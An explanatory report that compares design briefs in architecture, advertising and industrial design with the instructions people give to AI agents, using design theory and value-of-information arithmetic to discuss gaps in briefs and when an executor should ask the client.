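# What studies of design briefs reveal about communicating intent to capable AI agents

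## What a design brief is and how an AI agent's task resembles one

A design brief is a client's written or spoken statement of what they want from a piece of design work. It typically covers the work's purpose, audience, constraints, budget and deliverables, and the criteria by which the client will judge the result. A building, kettle or advertising campaign can match every line of its brief and still be wrong for the client, and design researchers have studied that failure for decades. AI agents are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as files, code and web search. The instructions a person types to an agent are also a brief, and people who give work to agents now run into a very similar failure.

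The term "design brief" has no single agreed definition. Colombi and Nocek (2024) point out in *Design Heresy* that product and graphic designers tend to mean a set of specifications for an object, strategic designers a set of objectives, and design teachers a description of an issue for students to address. The broad sense, what the client wants from the work, covers all of these.

### What goes into a brief, and who writes it

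Read and Bohemia (2012), in *The Functions of the Design Brief*, reproduce a long checklist that includes the business case, background research, target audiences, functional requirements, deadlines, deliverables and measures of performance. Much graphic design work needs less detail. Design102's *How to get the most out of your agency briefing* (2024), advice from a UK government design team, starts with four basics: what the client wants to achieve, who the communication is for, the key dates (including who signs off the work) and the budget, even if it is only a rough figure.

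Architecture has the most formal briefing process. The *Plan of Work 2020* from RIBA, the Royal Institute of British Architects, splits a building project into eight stages, numbered from 0, and design starts only at Stage 2. At Stage 0, the client's own team works out what the client needs and whether a building is the best way to get it. A firm that has outgrown its office, for example, might do as well renting desks nearby. At Stage 1, the team prepares the Project Brief, which sets out the client's desired outcomes, sustainability targets, the expected quality and a schedule of spaces. The architect may draft the brief instead, and RIBA's *Preparation and briefing checklist* includes this task. The brief stays "live" through Stage 2 while the architect develops a concept. If the concept departs from the brief, the two sides either amend the brief or record an agreed exemption, which RIBA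 calls a derogation. Large clients add their own rules. Imperial College London's *Client Brief* lists twelve groups that a project manager may have to consult, from fire safety to finance, and requires senior staff to freeze the brief at the end of Stage 2.

Industrial designers spread the contents of a brief over several documents. For *Briefing Beyond Documentation*, Park-Lee and Person (2018) collected such documents from design consultants in Finland. They included standard agreements about rights and payment, offers that set out scope, steps, time and fees, and sometimes a separate specification whose contents ranged from brand image to operating temperature. Consultants write the offers, so a good part of the client's brief is written by the designer.

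In advertising, the client's marketing staff write the brief and the agency responds to it. In *The best way for a client to brief an agency*, Mark Ritson and the firm BetterBriefs treat objectives, audience and budget as the core of the brief and say they must be adjusted together, so a smaller budget means a smaller audience and more modest objectives. They also want the client and agency to agree in advance how they will judge ideas.

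Sources disagree about how much a brief should specify. Imperial asks for "requirements, not solutions", and Ritson and BetterBriefs likewise tell clients to leave the solution to the agency. Read and Bohemia cite writers who go further and recommend deliberately "fuzzy" briefs for breakthrough work, though a tight brief suits a modest update to an existing product. A client can therefore reasonably leave a choice such as wall colour to the designer, but it is a fault if the client forgets to mention that the wall must survive weekly disinfection.

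### The document and the conversation

Briefing is the exchange in which client and designer settle what the brief means, and it often continues after work begins. Park-Lee and Person note that the research literature uses "brief" for the document and "briefing" for the process, although the Finnish consultants used various terms. ISBA, which represents British advertisers, divides the process into clarifying, writing and then meeting.

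Practitioners warn against relying on a written brief or a conversation alone. The design-management writer Peter Phillips, whom Read and Bohemia summarise, blames purely verbal briefs for delays, misunderstandings and angry confrontations. Ritson and BetterBriefs call a brief that the client sends only by email a wasted opportunity, and hold that briefing isn't finished until the agency says it understands. Both warnings come from professional experience rather than measurement, but they are compatible, since a written page gives both sides something to go back to and a conversation brings out what the page left out.

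### A waiting room, and four kinds of gap

Here is an invented brief, of the sort a small clinic might send to an interior designer:

> We run a clinic with six doctors and want a better waiting room, one that patients complain about less. The present room is dated and that is what puts people off. It has 24 seats and we cannot make it larger. Adults and children both use it. The new room should feel calm but not cold. We have £30,000 for furniture, lighting and decoration. Please show us two concepts by 1 March and finish by the end of May. We will call it a success if complaints halve within six months.

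The clinic's brief is decent by the standard of the checklists. It has a purpose, an audience, constraints, a budget, deliverables and even a measure of success. But it is underspecified, which means that it leaves out requirements or states them vaguely, so work can follow its wording and still fail the client. A requirement is a condition the finished work must meet to serve the client well, whether or not anyone stated it. The brief has four different gaps in its requirements.

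The clinic's infection-control nurse does not allow fabric seats. The manager who wrote the brief left this out because everybody at the clinic knows it. This is an *unstated* requirement, which the client knows but did not mention, and one question would reveal it.

"Calm but not cold" is harder, because the manager would recognise such a room at once but could not say what paint, lamps and spacing would produce it. A requirement that the client knows but cannot put into words is *tacit*. According to RIBA's advice on quality, clients can put their aspirations in writing but express them better with images of similar projects.

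Nobody at the clinic has thought about whether children should have their own corner or sit among the adults. This requirement is *unformed*, meaning that the client has not yet decided. If the designer asks, the manager will probably answer, but may make up the answer on the spot.

A requirement is *mistaken* when the client believes something false about it. The remark about the room being dated would be an example if most of the complaint forms were about patients sitting for forty minutes with no idea whether anyone had forgotten them. The brief states the wrong belief clearly and the manager, if asked, would only repeat it, but reading the complaint forms would correct it.

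This fourfold division is specific to this report, not an established taxonomy, and real cases can fit more than one category. It is useful because each kind of gap has a different remedy, yet the gaps can look identical on paper. For example, the brief mentions neither fabric seats nor a children's corner. A designer who has only the brief cannot tell that the manager could decide about the seats in a second but has never considered a children's corner.

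The mistaken belief also shows what designers mean by a frame, a way of seeing a situation that determines what counts as the problem and as a good answer. The manager sees a decoration problem, so good answers are chairs and lamps. If the same complaints are seen as an information problem, good answers are a screen with waiting times or a word from the receptionist. The philosopher Donald Schön, whom Colombi and Nocek quote, held that practitioners construct problems from situations that are "puzzling, troubling, and uncertain" rather than receiving them ready-made. Reframing means replacing the client's frame with another that both client and designer accept. A designer who spends the £30,000 on screens without telling anyone has not reframed the problem, because the client has not accepted the new frame.

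### How an AI agent receives a task

Suppose the manager gives the same paragraph to an AI agent and asks for a floor plan, a priced furniture list and two concept images. The agent is now the executor, which from here on means whoever does the work from a brief, human or machine. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent keeps working. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a user who states the result and then watches, redirects or steps away while the agent reads files, runs commands and makes changes. Other agents operate web browsers, compile research or control robots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used products.

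An agent receives its task in several ways. One is the prompt, the request itself, which does not have to be in words. In *ADEPTS*, a framework for designing agents (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), prompts also include pictures of the desired result, such as a photograph of a furnished room for a robot to reproduce, and corrections to an earlier attempt.

The agent might also have access to files, such as the clinic's floor plan and complaint forms. Early versions of Claude Code relied on software that picked out relevant passages and gave them to the model. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) recounts that the company's engineers later gave the model a search tool so that it could find them itself. An agent with such a tool can sometimes discover an unstated requirement without asking the client, if somebody wrote it down. It could even catch the mistaken belief about the decoration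 if it read the complaints.

Many users also keep standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. More than 60,000 open-source software projects use one common format, AGENTS.md. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic advises users to write down whatever they would otherwise explain again, to keep each file under 200 lines, and to make instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". A rule like "no fabric seats" belongs in such a file. The file cannot include what the client has not decided, and the model treats it as context, so it will probably follow the instructions but may not.

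Some agents also have a tool for asking the user questions. In Claude Code, the agent can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four suggested answers, and work pauses until the user replies. A developer can add a free-text box for cases where none of the suggestions is right. The agent cannot use the tool if a developer restricts its tools and forgets to include this one, and the subagents that handle parts of a job for Claude Code do not have it at all. Anthropic's engineers built the tool because users took too long to answer questions in plain text. They first tried attaching questions to the agent's plan, but this confused the model because an answer could contradict the plan.

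The client partly decides whether an agent should ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes one sample instruction to infer the most useful action and proceed, and another to hold back and offer recommendations when the intent is ambiguous. D'Oro and colleagues are firmer, saying that an agent should clarify "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". They say requests are ambiguous because users do not realise that they need to be precise, users do not know what the agent can do, and language itself is ambiguous. These reasons all concern clients who know what they want but convey it badly. They do not cover clients who have yet to work out what they need or are mistaken about it.

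An agent that does not ask questions will still produce something. *Be clear and direct*, an earlier Anthropic guide, describes a vague request for a marketing email that led the model to make up details where it lacked context. Similarly, the clinic's manager might receive a tidy furniture list that includes 24 fabric chairs.

### Where the comparison holds, and where it weakens

A brief matters for designers and AI agents for the same three reasons. Both have skills the client lacks, so the client describes a result and often cannot judge the steps toward it. Both choose how to do the work, and in doing so decide many details the client never mentioned. And both do much of the work out of the client's sight, so a wrong guess can affect everything that depends on it before the client notices.

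Design briefs and prompts are also close to interchangeable. For its poster tasks, *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI-generated images with award-winning design, calls for standalone briefs written for "a designer who has not seen the attached poster" and then gives such briefs to image models. Anthropic compares its model to "a brilliant but new employee" who does not know the user's norms, and suggests showing a prompt to a colleague with little context, because if the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. This is a sensible test for unstated requirements, but it does not help with mistaken ones, since the colleague may well share the mistake.

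The gaps in a brief come mostly from the client, who is the same person whether the brief goes to a designer or an AI agent. What designers know about clients' omissions should therefore carry over to agents better than what they know about how the recipient responds to a brief, where designers and agents differ in at least six ways.

Designers have professional training and answer for their work. Of the 19 consultants Park-Lee and Person interviewed, 18 had degrees in industrial design and one in architecture, and they averaged 18 years of experience. Ritson and BetterBriefs say that an agency becomes accountable for the work when it accepts a brief, and they urge agencies to turn down briefs they are unhappy with. An AI model may match an architect's knowledge of fire regulations, but it holds no professional licence and signs no contract, so responsibility stays with the people and companies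 that use or supply it.

Pay also shapes the conversation. Park-Lee and Person found that consultants work out what the client needs while trying to win the job, and that the offer then fixes scope and fees in a way that makes later changes awkward. An agent has an advantage here, because it has no commission to win and its user can rewrite the brief at any time without renegotiating anything.

People who share a culture fill many gaps in a brief without noticing. Read and Bohemia describe an "implicit mutual understanding" among departments of the same company, even in different countries. Training on an enormous amount of text gives a model a great deal of information about clinics in general, but someone has to supply the information about this one.

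A designer on a third job for the clinic remembers the argument about the fabric chairs. Each Claude Code session starts fresh, with only the standing instructions and the agent's own notes carried over. Those notes narrow the difference between the agent and the designer, but they contain only what the agent thought worth recording.

How much work a draft takes affects whether it is better to ask about an unclear brief or to start drafting. A concept can take a designer days, and RIBA warns that detailed work on a concept without the client's backing may be wasted, so it is better to talk first. An agent can produce several versions of the waiting room with little effort, and three pictures may well clarify "calm but not cold" better than any question would. This shifts work to the client, who has to look at all the versions and notice what is wrong.

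The last difference is that an agent acts faster, which works against the client. A building project has approvals between its stages, and weeks in which the manager might happen to talk to the nurse. An agent with permission to place orders could have bought the chairs within hours. Developers can make an agent stop for approval before steps such as deleting files, but approving a single step does not give an undecided client time to think.

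## Why a brief cannot state everything, and when asking pays

A client who worries about gaps can write a longer brief, and for many jobs that is enough. Three classic texts on design and planning, two from 1973 and one from 1983, give different reasons why adding detail eventually stops helping, though none shows that every brief has to be incomplete. Whoever does the work still has to decide what to do about a given gap. Decision theory has a simple rule for this, which is to compare the benefit of an answer with the burden of asking.

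### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wanted to know whether the problem-solving programs of his day could ever take on work like designing a house. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six conditions that a perfectly well-structured problem would meet. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent the moves from one state to another. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge it might gain along the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the real world, the solver's model of that world reflects the laws of nature exactly. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation and search.

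Designing a house meets almost none of these criteria. Nobody has a definite test for a good house at the start. The architect might consider a geodesic dome or an A-frame, in wood or even in ice, and could keep adding options to any list. Models and drawings predict the finished building only roughly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, presumably without his intending it. The client in Simon's example supplies a family size or a number of rooms, and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Talking to the client adds more information, but Simon expects that these conversations "will still leave the design goals quite incompletely specified".

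Architects manage anyway because they break the job up. They divide a house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. When the architect gets to the heating, they recall its requirements or look them up in a handbook, such as holding the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. At any given moment the architect is working on something fairly definite. Simon calls the problem "well structured in the small" but ill structured in the large. The client doesn't have to state many of the requirements, since the architect's training supplies them once they become relevant.

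Simon also considers gathering everything relevant at the outset. He thinks this would achieve little, because a solver that can attend to only a few things at a time would still have to find the right item at the right moment. That argument applies less to a current AI model, which can take in a long document at once, as the programs of 1973 could not. But someone would still have to write the document, and would have to think of the heating before the design work reached it.

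When a job is broken up, the pieces interfere with one another. A later decision can undo an earlier one after everybody has forgotten the reasons for it, and some requirements never occur to anyone. Simon's example of an organisation that guards against this is the British navy. To design a battleship, the Sea Lords first set out the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms, then some fourteen departments added their own requirements in turn, and round-table conferences settled the conflicts. In the clinic, the infection-control nurse has the role of one of these departments, and if nobody consults the nurse, the fabric seats stay in the design.

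Simon argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that AI would not need fundamentally new methods for the ill-structured ones. By his criteria, even a whole game of chess is ill structured. Reed revisited the claim after four decades of further research in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*. He supports it, but adds that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

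Simon also makes an exception for the architect who reuses a standard house plan, and a lot of briefs are like that. A request to convert a folder of photographs to another format, or for the same newsletter as last month with new dates, may leave nothing important open. How well defined a job is also depends partly on who does it, because a more powerful solver can practicably search more. A more capable agent can therefore turn more of a vague job into definite pieces by itself. It still can't test whether the result is "calm but not cold", because only the manager can apply that test.

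### When the problem depends on the solution

Simon's architect at least knows that the job is a house. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber describe problems where even that is undecided. They call these problems "wicked", as opposed to "tame" ones like an equation or a chess puzzle. Their central claim is that nobody can fully state a wicked problem before having an idea of how to solve it.

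One of their examples is poverty. If poverty means low income, the planner has to ask what causes low income. The cause might be a weak economy or a lack of skills. Each explanation points to a remedy, and the remedy determines which facts the planner needs, such as facts about investment for a weak economy or about schools for a lack of skills. To include all the facts in the problem statement, the planner would first have to think of every possible remedy.

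The same thing happens on a small scale in the waiting room. If the solution is new chairs, the designer needs to know the cleaning rules and how many patients use walking frames. If it is a screen showing waiting times, the designer instead needs to know whether the appointment software records that a doctor is running late. The manager has no reason to mention the software in a brief about decoration. This is a stronger argument than Simon's against writing a longer brief, because it applies even to a careful client with unlimited patience.

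This argument applies to fewer jobs, though. Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy, where the people affected want different things and every attempt permanently changes the city. Replacing 24 worn chairs with 24 of the same model is a tame problem. The argument is also weaker once client and designer agree on a kind of solution. After the clinic has chosen a screen, for example, somebody can list most of what the installer needs to know. Rittel and Webber relied on reasoning and examples rather than observation of designers, although Dorst and Cross later recorded designers at work and saw problem and solution develop together.

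Simon and Rittel and Webber, all writing in 1973, disagree about how much it helps to break a problem up. Simon treats it as the way designers get the work done. If Rittel and Webber are right, the choice of pieces already commits the designer to a kind of solution, so a designer who breaks a waiting room down into seats, lamps and paint will never arrive at telling people how long they must wait. Simon partly concedes this when he remarks that an architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will end up with a different building.

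### Schön on setting the problem

Schön (1983), in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, objects to the view that professionals mainly solve problems. Somebody first has to set the problem by deciding what to pay attention to, what is wrong and which ends to pursue. In his example, deciding which road to build involves intertwined questions of geography, money and politics. Once that is decided, engineers have techniques for building the road well. If the road then unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood, they again face intertwined questions that engineering techniques can't resolve. Schön calls setting a problem naming and framing, which is the source of the idea of a frame in the clinic example.

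Schön names Simon as one of the people who miss this. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon had proposed a science of design built on optimisation, with examples such as finding the cheapest diet that provides enough vitamins, stays under 2,000 calories and includes rutabaga no more than once a week. Schön replies that such methods work only on problems that someone has already extracted from a messy situation. That criticism is fair to the diet example but less fair to Simon's 1973 paper, which is largely about how a solver adds structure along the way. Simon admits there that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem. But even in that paper, the solver adds structure by remembering more requirements, and a designer could remember every requirement for a chair without questioning whether the clinic needs chairs.

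Schön's second point that bears on briefs is that people can recognise things they cannot describe. One of his examples, from the architect Christopher Alexander, is of Slovak peasants who for generations wove beautiful shawls from yarn they dyed at home. They had no rules for a good shawl, but they recognised a bad one and did not repeat it. When factory-made aniline dyes arrived, the shawls got worse, because the weavers could spot a bad fit only within a familiar pattern. Schön also quotes Geoffrey Vickers's observation that people can describe a departure from a norm much more clearly than the norm itself.

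The clinic's manager is in the same position with "calm but not cold", and the example of the aniline dyes shows the risk of relying on pictures to solve this problem. A manager who has seen a hundred ordinary waiting rooms will judge another ordinary one well but may misjudge a very unusual one.

Schön's next chapter, *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, follows Petra, an architecture student designing a primary school. She is stuck because she can't fit the shape of the building to an awkward slope. Her teacher, Quist, lays tracing paper over her drawings and tells her that the site is too "screwy" to follow, so she should impose a geometry on it, even an arbitrary one, and break it open later if need be. He steps her three L-shaped classroom blocks down the slope. The ground drops about 15 feet, so each level sits roughly five feet below the next, and Quist sees that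 this leaves nooks about as high as a child. A gallery that Petra had treated as just a passage becomes the main feature of the plan.

Nobody had asked for nooks, and they became worth having only when the drawing showed that the levels would differ by about the right amount. In an interview recorded by Bennett in *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, Schön said more generally that "there is no direct path between the designer's intention and the outcome". The school example is good evidence that drawing can produce requirements that no earlier conversation would have turned up. It is weaker evidence about briefs, because it is a single review of about twenty minutes between a teacher and a student, with no client present to say whether the school wanted nooks or would pay for them.

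### What an answer is worth

An executor who notices a gap in the brief can ask the client, proceed with the most likely reading, or show the client a quick draft. *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing, in 1966, a theory that helps with this choice. The theory measures information by how much it improves a decision, so an answer that would not change what the executor does has no value.

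The simplest version assumes that the answer will be correct. Its value, which decision theorists call the value of perfect information, is the lowest expected loss the executor can achieve without the answer, minus the expected loss with it:

> V = min over a of [ Σ p(s) × L(a, s) ] − Σ p(s) × [ min over a of L(a, s) ]

Here s is a possible reading of the brief, p(s) is its probability, and L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a when s is the right reading. In the first term, the executor has to choose one action for all the readings. In the second, it learns the right reading before choosing the best action for it. The executor should ask when V is greater than the loss from asking.

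Suppose the clinic's brief does not mention whether the waiting room will close during the work. The designer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it will close and a 0.3 chance that it must stay open, and a plan made for the wrong case would take 10 hours to redo. Without asking, the designer's best option is to assume that the room will close, which means an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours of rework. Asking takes half an hour of everybody's time and removes that risk, so the designer should ask. With these numbers, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%.

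Suppose the job goes instead to an AI agent that can produce a plan in about a minute. If a wrong draft wastes 0.4 hours in all, including the manager's time to look at it and reply, the answer saves only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 hours on average. That is less time than the question takes, so the agent should draft a plan and show it. Even if the two readings were equally likely, the answer would save only 0.2 hours.

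These figures depend on the manager noticing that the draft is wrong. If the manager misses the mistake one time in five, and a missed mistake wastes the full 10 hours later, the expected loss from drafting rises to about 0.7 hours and asking is again the better choice.

Irreversible steps also change the calculation. Suppose the agent can place orders, and ordering now has a 1% chance of causing a loss worth 200 hours, perhaps because the supplier will not take back 24 chairs that the clinic may not use. If a question would reveal the problem in time, the answer is worth 0.01 × 200 = 2 hours, so the agent should ask even though it is 99% sure. A way to undo the step can make the question unnecessary. If the agent could order the same chairs on a returnable basis for 0.3 hours' worth of extra trouble, the answer would be worth slightly less than 0.3 hours, and asking would no longer be worthwhile.

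In practice, the hard part is estimating the downsides of asking a question. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing details from agents' tasks to see what happens, lists three: the person is interrupted, work is delayed until the reply comes, and the agent loses trust if it asks too much. The paper argues that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these downsides, but it leaves the full calculation to future work. The delay can be the largest of the three. A question that takes ten seconds to answer can leave an agent idle all night if it arrives after the manager has gone home and the agent has no other work.

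To choose which details to remove, Pu and colleagues have a model score each one for how critical it is and how easy it is to guess, then multiply the first score by one minus the second. This has much the same form as the calculation above, which multiplies the loss from a wrong guess by the chance of making one. The scores can serve as a rough check when proper probabilities are unavailable, as they nearly always are.

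### The rule and the four kinds of gap

The arithmetic works only if the client knows the answer and the executor can list the possible readings. Both conditions hold for the question about closing the room. Design theory gives reasons to expect that they often fail, and they fail differently for each of the four kinds of gap in the clinic's brief.

The rule fits *unstated* requirements best, because by definition the client knows the answer. But the executor may not know there is anything to ask. A designer who has never worked in healthcare may not imagine that anyone could object to a fabric seat. That designer assigns "fabric is fine" a probability of 1, so the formula gives a question about it a value of exactly zero, even though this is where asking would help most. This is Simon's requirement that never comes to anyone's mind. More careful calculation won't reveal it, but a broad question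 might, such as "What would make you send a chair back?" Experience of clinics might also reveal it, as might the cleaning policy if the executor has access to it.

When a requirement is *tacit*, the executor can list some readings, but the client cannot choose among them in words. If the designer asks how warm the room should feel, the client will say something like "not too warm", which barely changes how likely each reading is. The designer can also ask by showing three pictures. As with other questions, the pictures are worth making if the client's reaction is likely to change the design enough to justify the effort. They are easy to justify when an agent can make them in minutes.

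An *unformed* requirement has no correct interpretation yet. If the manager has never thought about a children's corner, a probability of 0.6 that the clinic wants one does not describe any fact about the clinic. The manager may say yes to be agreeable, then change course after seeing how many seats the corner takes up. Rittel and Webber would expect this, since whether a corner is a good idea depends on the layout. The question can still be worth asking because it starts the manager thinking, though the formula omits that benefit. It is probably better to ask while showing the manager a layout.

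A *mistaken* requirement is the most awkward kind, because a client who is asked about it will answer promptly and wrongly. Decision theory has a way to value unreliable answers. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, uses the example of an economist who predicts a rising market in 80% of the cases where the market does rise, and in 15% of those where it stays flat. Students use Bayes' theorem to calculate from this track record the chance that a given prediction is right, and then work out what the predictions are worth.

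The same method works on the question about closing the room. If the manager's answer is right 80% of the time whichever case is true, the designer who follows it still expects to lose 2 hours, so the answer is worth 1 hour instead of 3. If the manager is right only 70% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the designer was already 70% sure. If the manager is right 60% of the time and the designer believes every word, asking raises the expected loss from 3 hours to 4, on top of the time the question takes. A client's answer helps only when it is more likely to be right than the executor's own guess. It usually is on what the clinic allows and likes, but often isn't on why its patients complain. The complaint forms are a better source for that, and the executor can use the formula to decide whether they are worth an hour's reading. But the executor has to think of doubting the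 manager's explanation first, and the formula doesn't help with that.

The rule therefore works best inside what Simon calls the small, meaning the choices that remain after client and executor have agreed on what sort of problem they have. Those choices are often definite enough to put numbers on. Before that agreement, the list of possible readings depends on how the designer frames the problem, and a designer who sees a decoration problem will calculate the value only of questions about decoration, even if the client's problem is a different one.

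### Stated, inferred and true requirements

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a formal scheme for cases where clients do not know everything their own task requires. In its example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an AI agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request is sensible, but the shop's records show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost. An agent that does exactly as the owner asks will charge customers twice.

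Their scheme separates three sets of requirements. The *true requirements* are the conditions the finished work has to meet, here including that each customer pays exactly once. Each condition scores 1 if the work meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the scores are multiplied together, so a single failure makes the outcome 0. The *stated requirements* are what the user asks for, based on a partial and possibly mistaken understanding of the task. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's working estimate, which starts from the instruction and can change at every step. The specification gap is the difference between the requirements the user first states and the true ones.

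The gap can close in two ways. In the user-mediated route, the agent delivers its work, something visibly goes wrong, and the user understands a little more and writes a new instruction. The shop's owner, for example, learns about double charges from angry customers. In the agent-driven route, the agent reads the payment records or runs an experiment and corrects its estimate before delivering anything. Liu and colleagues call an agent outcome aligned if it meets all the true requirements while the user's statement of them is still partial. Current frontier models mostly fail to achieve this on TiGanEval, the benchmark built on these definitions.

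The scheme covers a case that the simple rule about asking misses. When the user doesn't know about a requirement, no question will bring it out directly, so the agent has to look elsewhere. The clinic's complaint forms serve the same purpose as the payment records. The scheme also shows why waiting for feedback is a problem, since the client discovers a requirement by suffering from its absence.

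It closely resembles reframing, since in both cases the executor goes beyond the client's words and the client ends up better off, but reframing can change the true requirements themselves. Liu and colleagues fix those requirements before the agent starts, and human reviewers check that the evidence in the project points to one required behaviour, so the user's understanding and the agent's estimate both move towards a fixed target. In Quist's case, there was no requirement about nooks to discover before he drew the levels.

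Whether an agent can infer the true requirement depends on what the client ultimately wants. The clinic's brief defines success as halving complaints within six months. If the manager cares only about that, the true requirement is "patients know how long they will wait" rather than the stated "a less dated room", and an agent that reads the forms can infer it much as it would infer the rule about double charging. But the manager may also want a smarter room for its own sake, or may have promised one to the doctors. Somebody at the clinic then has to decide how much that matters relative to reducing complaints, because the answer isn't in any file.

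Designers can take part in that decision only if they join early. *Briefing and Reframing*, Paton and Dorst's interview study of experienced visual communication designers, describes several ways designers work with clients. A "technician" arrives at the end of planning and helps shape neither the problem nor the solution, while a "collaborator" arrives at the beginning and helps shape both. An agent that receives a finished prompt is in the technician's position and can leave it only by going back to the client.

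This limits how far an agent can treat instructions as evidence. It can safely infer that nobody wants to pay twice. It may well be right if it infers that the clinic does not really want furniture, but a wrong guess would use up the £30,000 and the manager can answer in a minute, so the agent should show the manager the complaint forms and ask.

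## What designers and clients say about briefing

An executor can question the client's frame only if the client leaves room for it. Paton and Dorst asked fifteen experienced visual communication designers, whose field includes graphic design, web design and illustration, how briefing works on projects they considered "typical" and on others they considered "innovative". They sorted the answers into four modes, and the earlier a designer joins, the more say the designer has:

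| Mode | When the designer joins | Say in defining the problem | Say in shaping the solution | Revision back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | End of planning | No | No | Low |
| Facilitator | Near the end of planning | No | Partial | Low |
| Expert/artist | Midway through planning | Partial | Yes | Medium |
| Collaborator | Beginning of planning | Yes | Yes | High |

On the waiting-room job, a technician would get a list of chairs and a request to draw where they go. A facilitator would be told that the room needs new seating and would help choose it. An expert/artist would meet a manager with a partly formed idea of a better room, and would have freedom in the design and some influence over its purpose. A collaborator would get a phone call before a brief existed, perhaps from a manager with a pile of complaint forms.

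An agent given a finished prompt joins the project as late as the technician does and has no say in defining the problem. If the prompt is loosely worded, the agent also has to decide most of the solution. None of the four modes combines these two conditions.

In typical projects, the client expected the designer to solve the problem as given. Designers generally complied, and could reframe the problem only once the work was under way. In innovative projects, designers did research both with and for the client, and the problem was open to change.

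Paton and Dorst used phenomenography, a method that catalogues the different ways people experience the same thing. It doesn't measure how common each one is, so we can't use the study to estimate how often designers work as technicians. Paton and Dorst also looked for designers who seemed good at reframing, and they heard only the designers' side. A client might remember the same collaborator as someone who wouldn't simply do the work requested.

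### Persuading a client to see the problem differently

The designers described three barriers to reframing. The first is the client's belief that design means solving whatever problem the client presents. The second is fixation, where the client already has a particular result in mind and can't give it up. The third is what Paton and Dorst call "resistance to journey", where the client does not want to go through an open-ended process with the designer.

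Three practices help. The first is *metaphor and analogy*, which move the conversation from the object the client has pictured to the qualities it should have. One designer said that "graspable things" are easy to talk about but tone is harder. The clinic's manager has the same difficulty with "calm but not cold". Asking whether the room should feel more like a library or a hotel lobby gives the manager something to react to.

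*Contextual engagement* means getting involved in the client's situation, both to learn about it and to work out which activities might shift that client's view. At the clinic, the designer could spend a morning in the waiting room with the manager. *Conjecture* means proposing a possibility to see where it leads. The designer could ask whether the old chairs would still bother patients if they all knew exactly how long they had left to wait.

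The designers also asked clients leading questions to loosen their first framing of the problem. They wanted decision-makers to take part so that those people would adopt the new framing too. Their involvement matters when the manager who writes the brief is not the doctor who approves the spending.

An undecided client may simply follow a designer's leading questions, and then the "shared" frame is the designer's. The same could happen when an agent asks a question and supplies the possible answers, as Claude Code does. The designers had little reason to dwell on this risk, and nobody asked the clients, so the interviews don't show whether reframing left clients better off.

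### Why briefing is bound up with selling

Park-Lee and Person found that consultants settle the brief while trying to win the job. They interviewed 19 Finnish industrial designers in 2014, for 72 minutes on average, and interviewed nine of them again in 2016, asking them to correct unfinished diagrams of the findings. In the first round, the interviewer avoided the words "briefing" and "design brief" unless the consultant used them first.

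Nearly all the consultants charged for their time. To quote a fee, they had to estimate the hours, which required knowing what the client needed and what steps the work would take. Briefing therefore began at the first contact, before anyone had agreed to pay for it. The offer listed the hours for each phase, and clients often rejected or changed individual phases before signing. After that, the plan was more or less fixed. One consultant said the real conversations take place before the kick-off, and what follows is "just implementation".

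Consultants learn much of what they need to know after the initial briefing, when fieldwork reveals something, the client makes a new decision, or a different production method becomes available. Some clients are happy to change direction then, but few will increase the budget, so the consultant has to save hours elsewhere, for example by producing fewer drawings. More thorough briefing at the start would help, but the consultant might do this work and still not get the job. One consultant called briefing "free work", and another said a first project with a new customer is usually bad business.

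These incentives also discourage reframing. Suppose a designer suspects that the clinic's patients mind the wait more than the décor. Checking the complaint forms would take a day, probably unpaid, and if the designer is right, the job could end up smaller than the one the manager wanted to buy. Some consultants act against these incentives anyway. One had turned down work because the client would have done better to buy ready-made parts. Park-Lee and Person count this among the ways consultants build long relationships, where trust makes briefing simpler and the client often pays by the month or quarter instead of by the project.

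The client's design "culture", as the consultants called it, also affects how well briefing goes. Park-Lee and Person divide it into experience of hiring designers, knowledge of what design involves, attitude to its cost, and stewardship, meaning that someone in the organisation can say what it needs and bring the right departments together. Small companies were often the hardest clients because they had little idea how much time or money their requests would take. Large companies often had an in-house design buyer, which helped, although some consultants found that a buyer with a very strong vision left them little room to contribute.

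The consultants had developed three kinds of practice in response:

- *Customised communication* means adapting the conversation to the client. Consultants looked up the client's business beforehand, avoided jargon, explained the design process step by step and sketched during meetings. Several insisted on meeting face to face, because clients often supplied incomplete information and the consultant had to ask the right questions and interpret the replies.
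- *Codified conducts* are checklists and workshops that a consultant reuses from client to client. The checklists covered everything from intended use to manufacturing, and some were too long for a short first meeting. The workshops brought different departments together to write one "collective brief".
- *Productised services* are small packages with a fixed scope. A "Starter" gives a nervous client a few ideas or renderings for a modest fee. A "Stint" puts designers and the client's staff together for a short, intensive period of observation and prototyping, before anybody has to define the full project.

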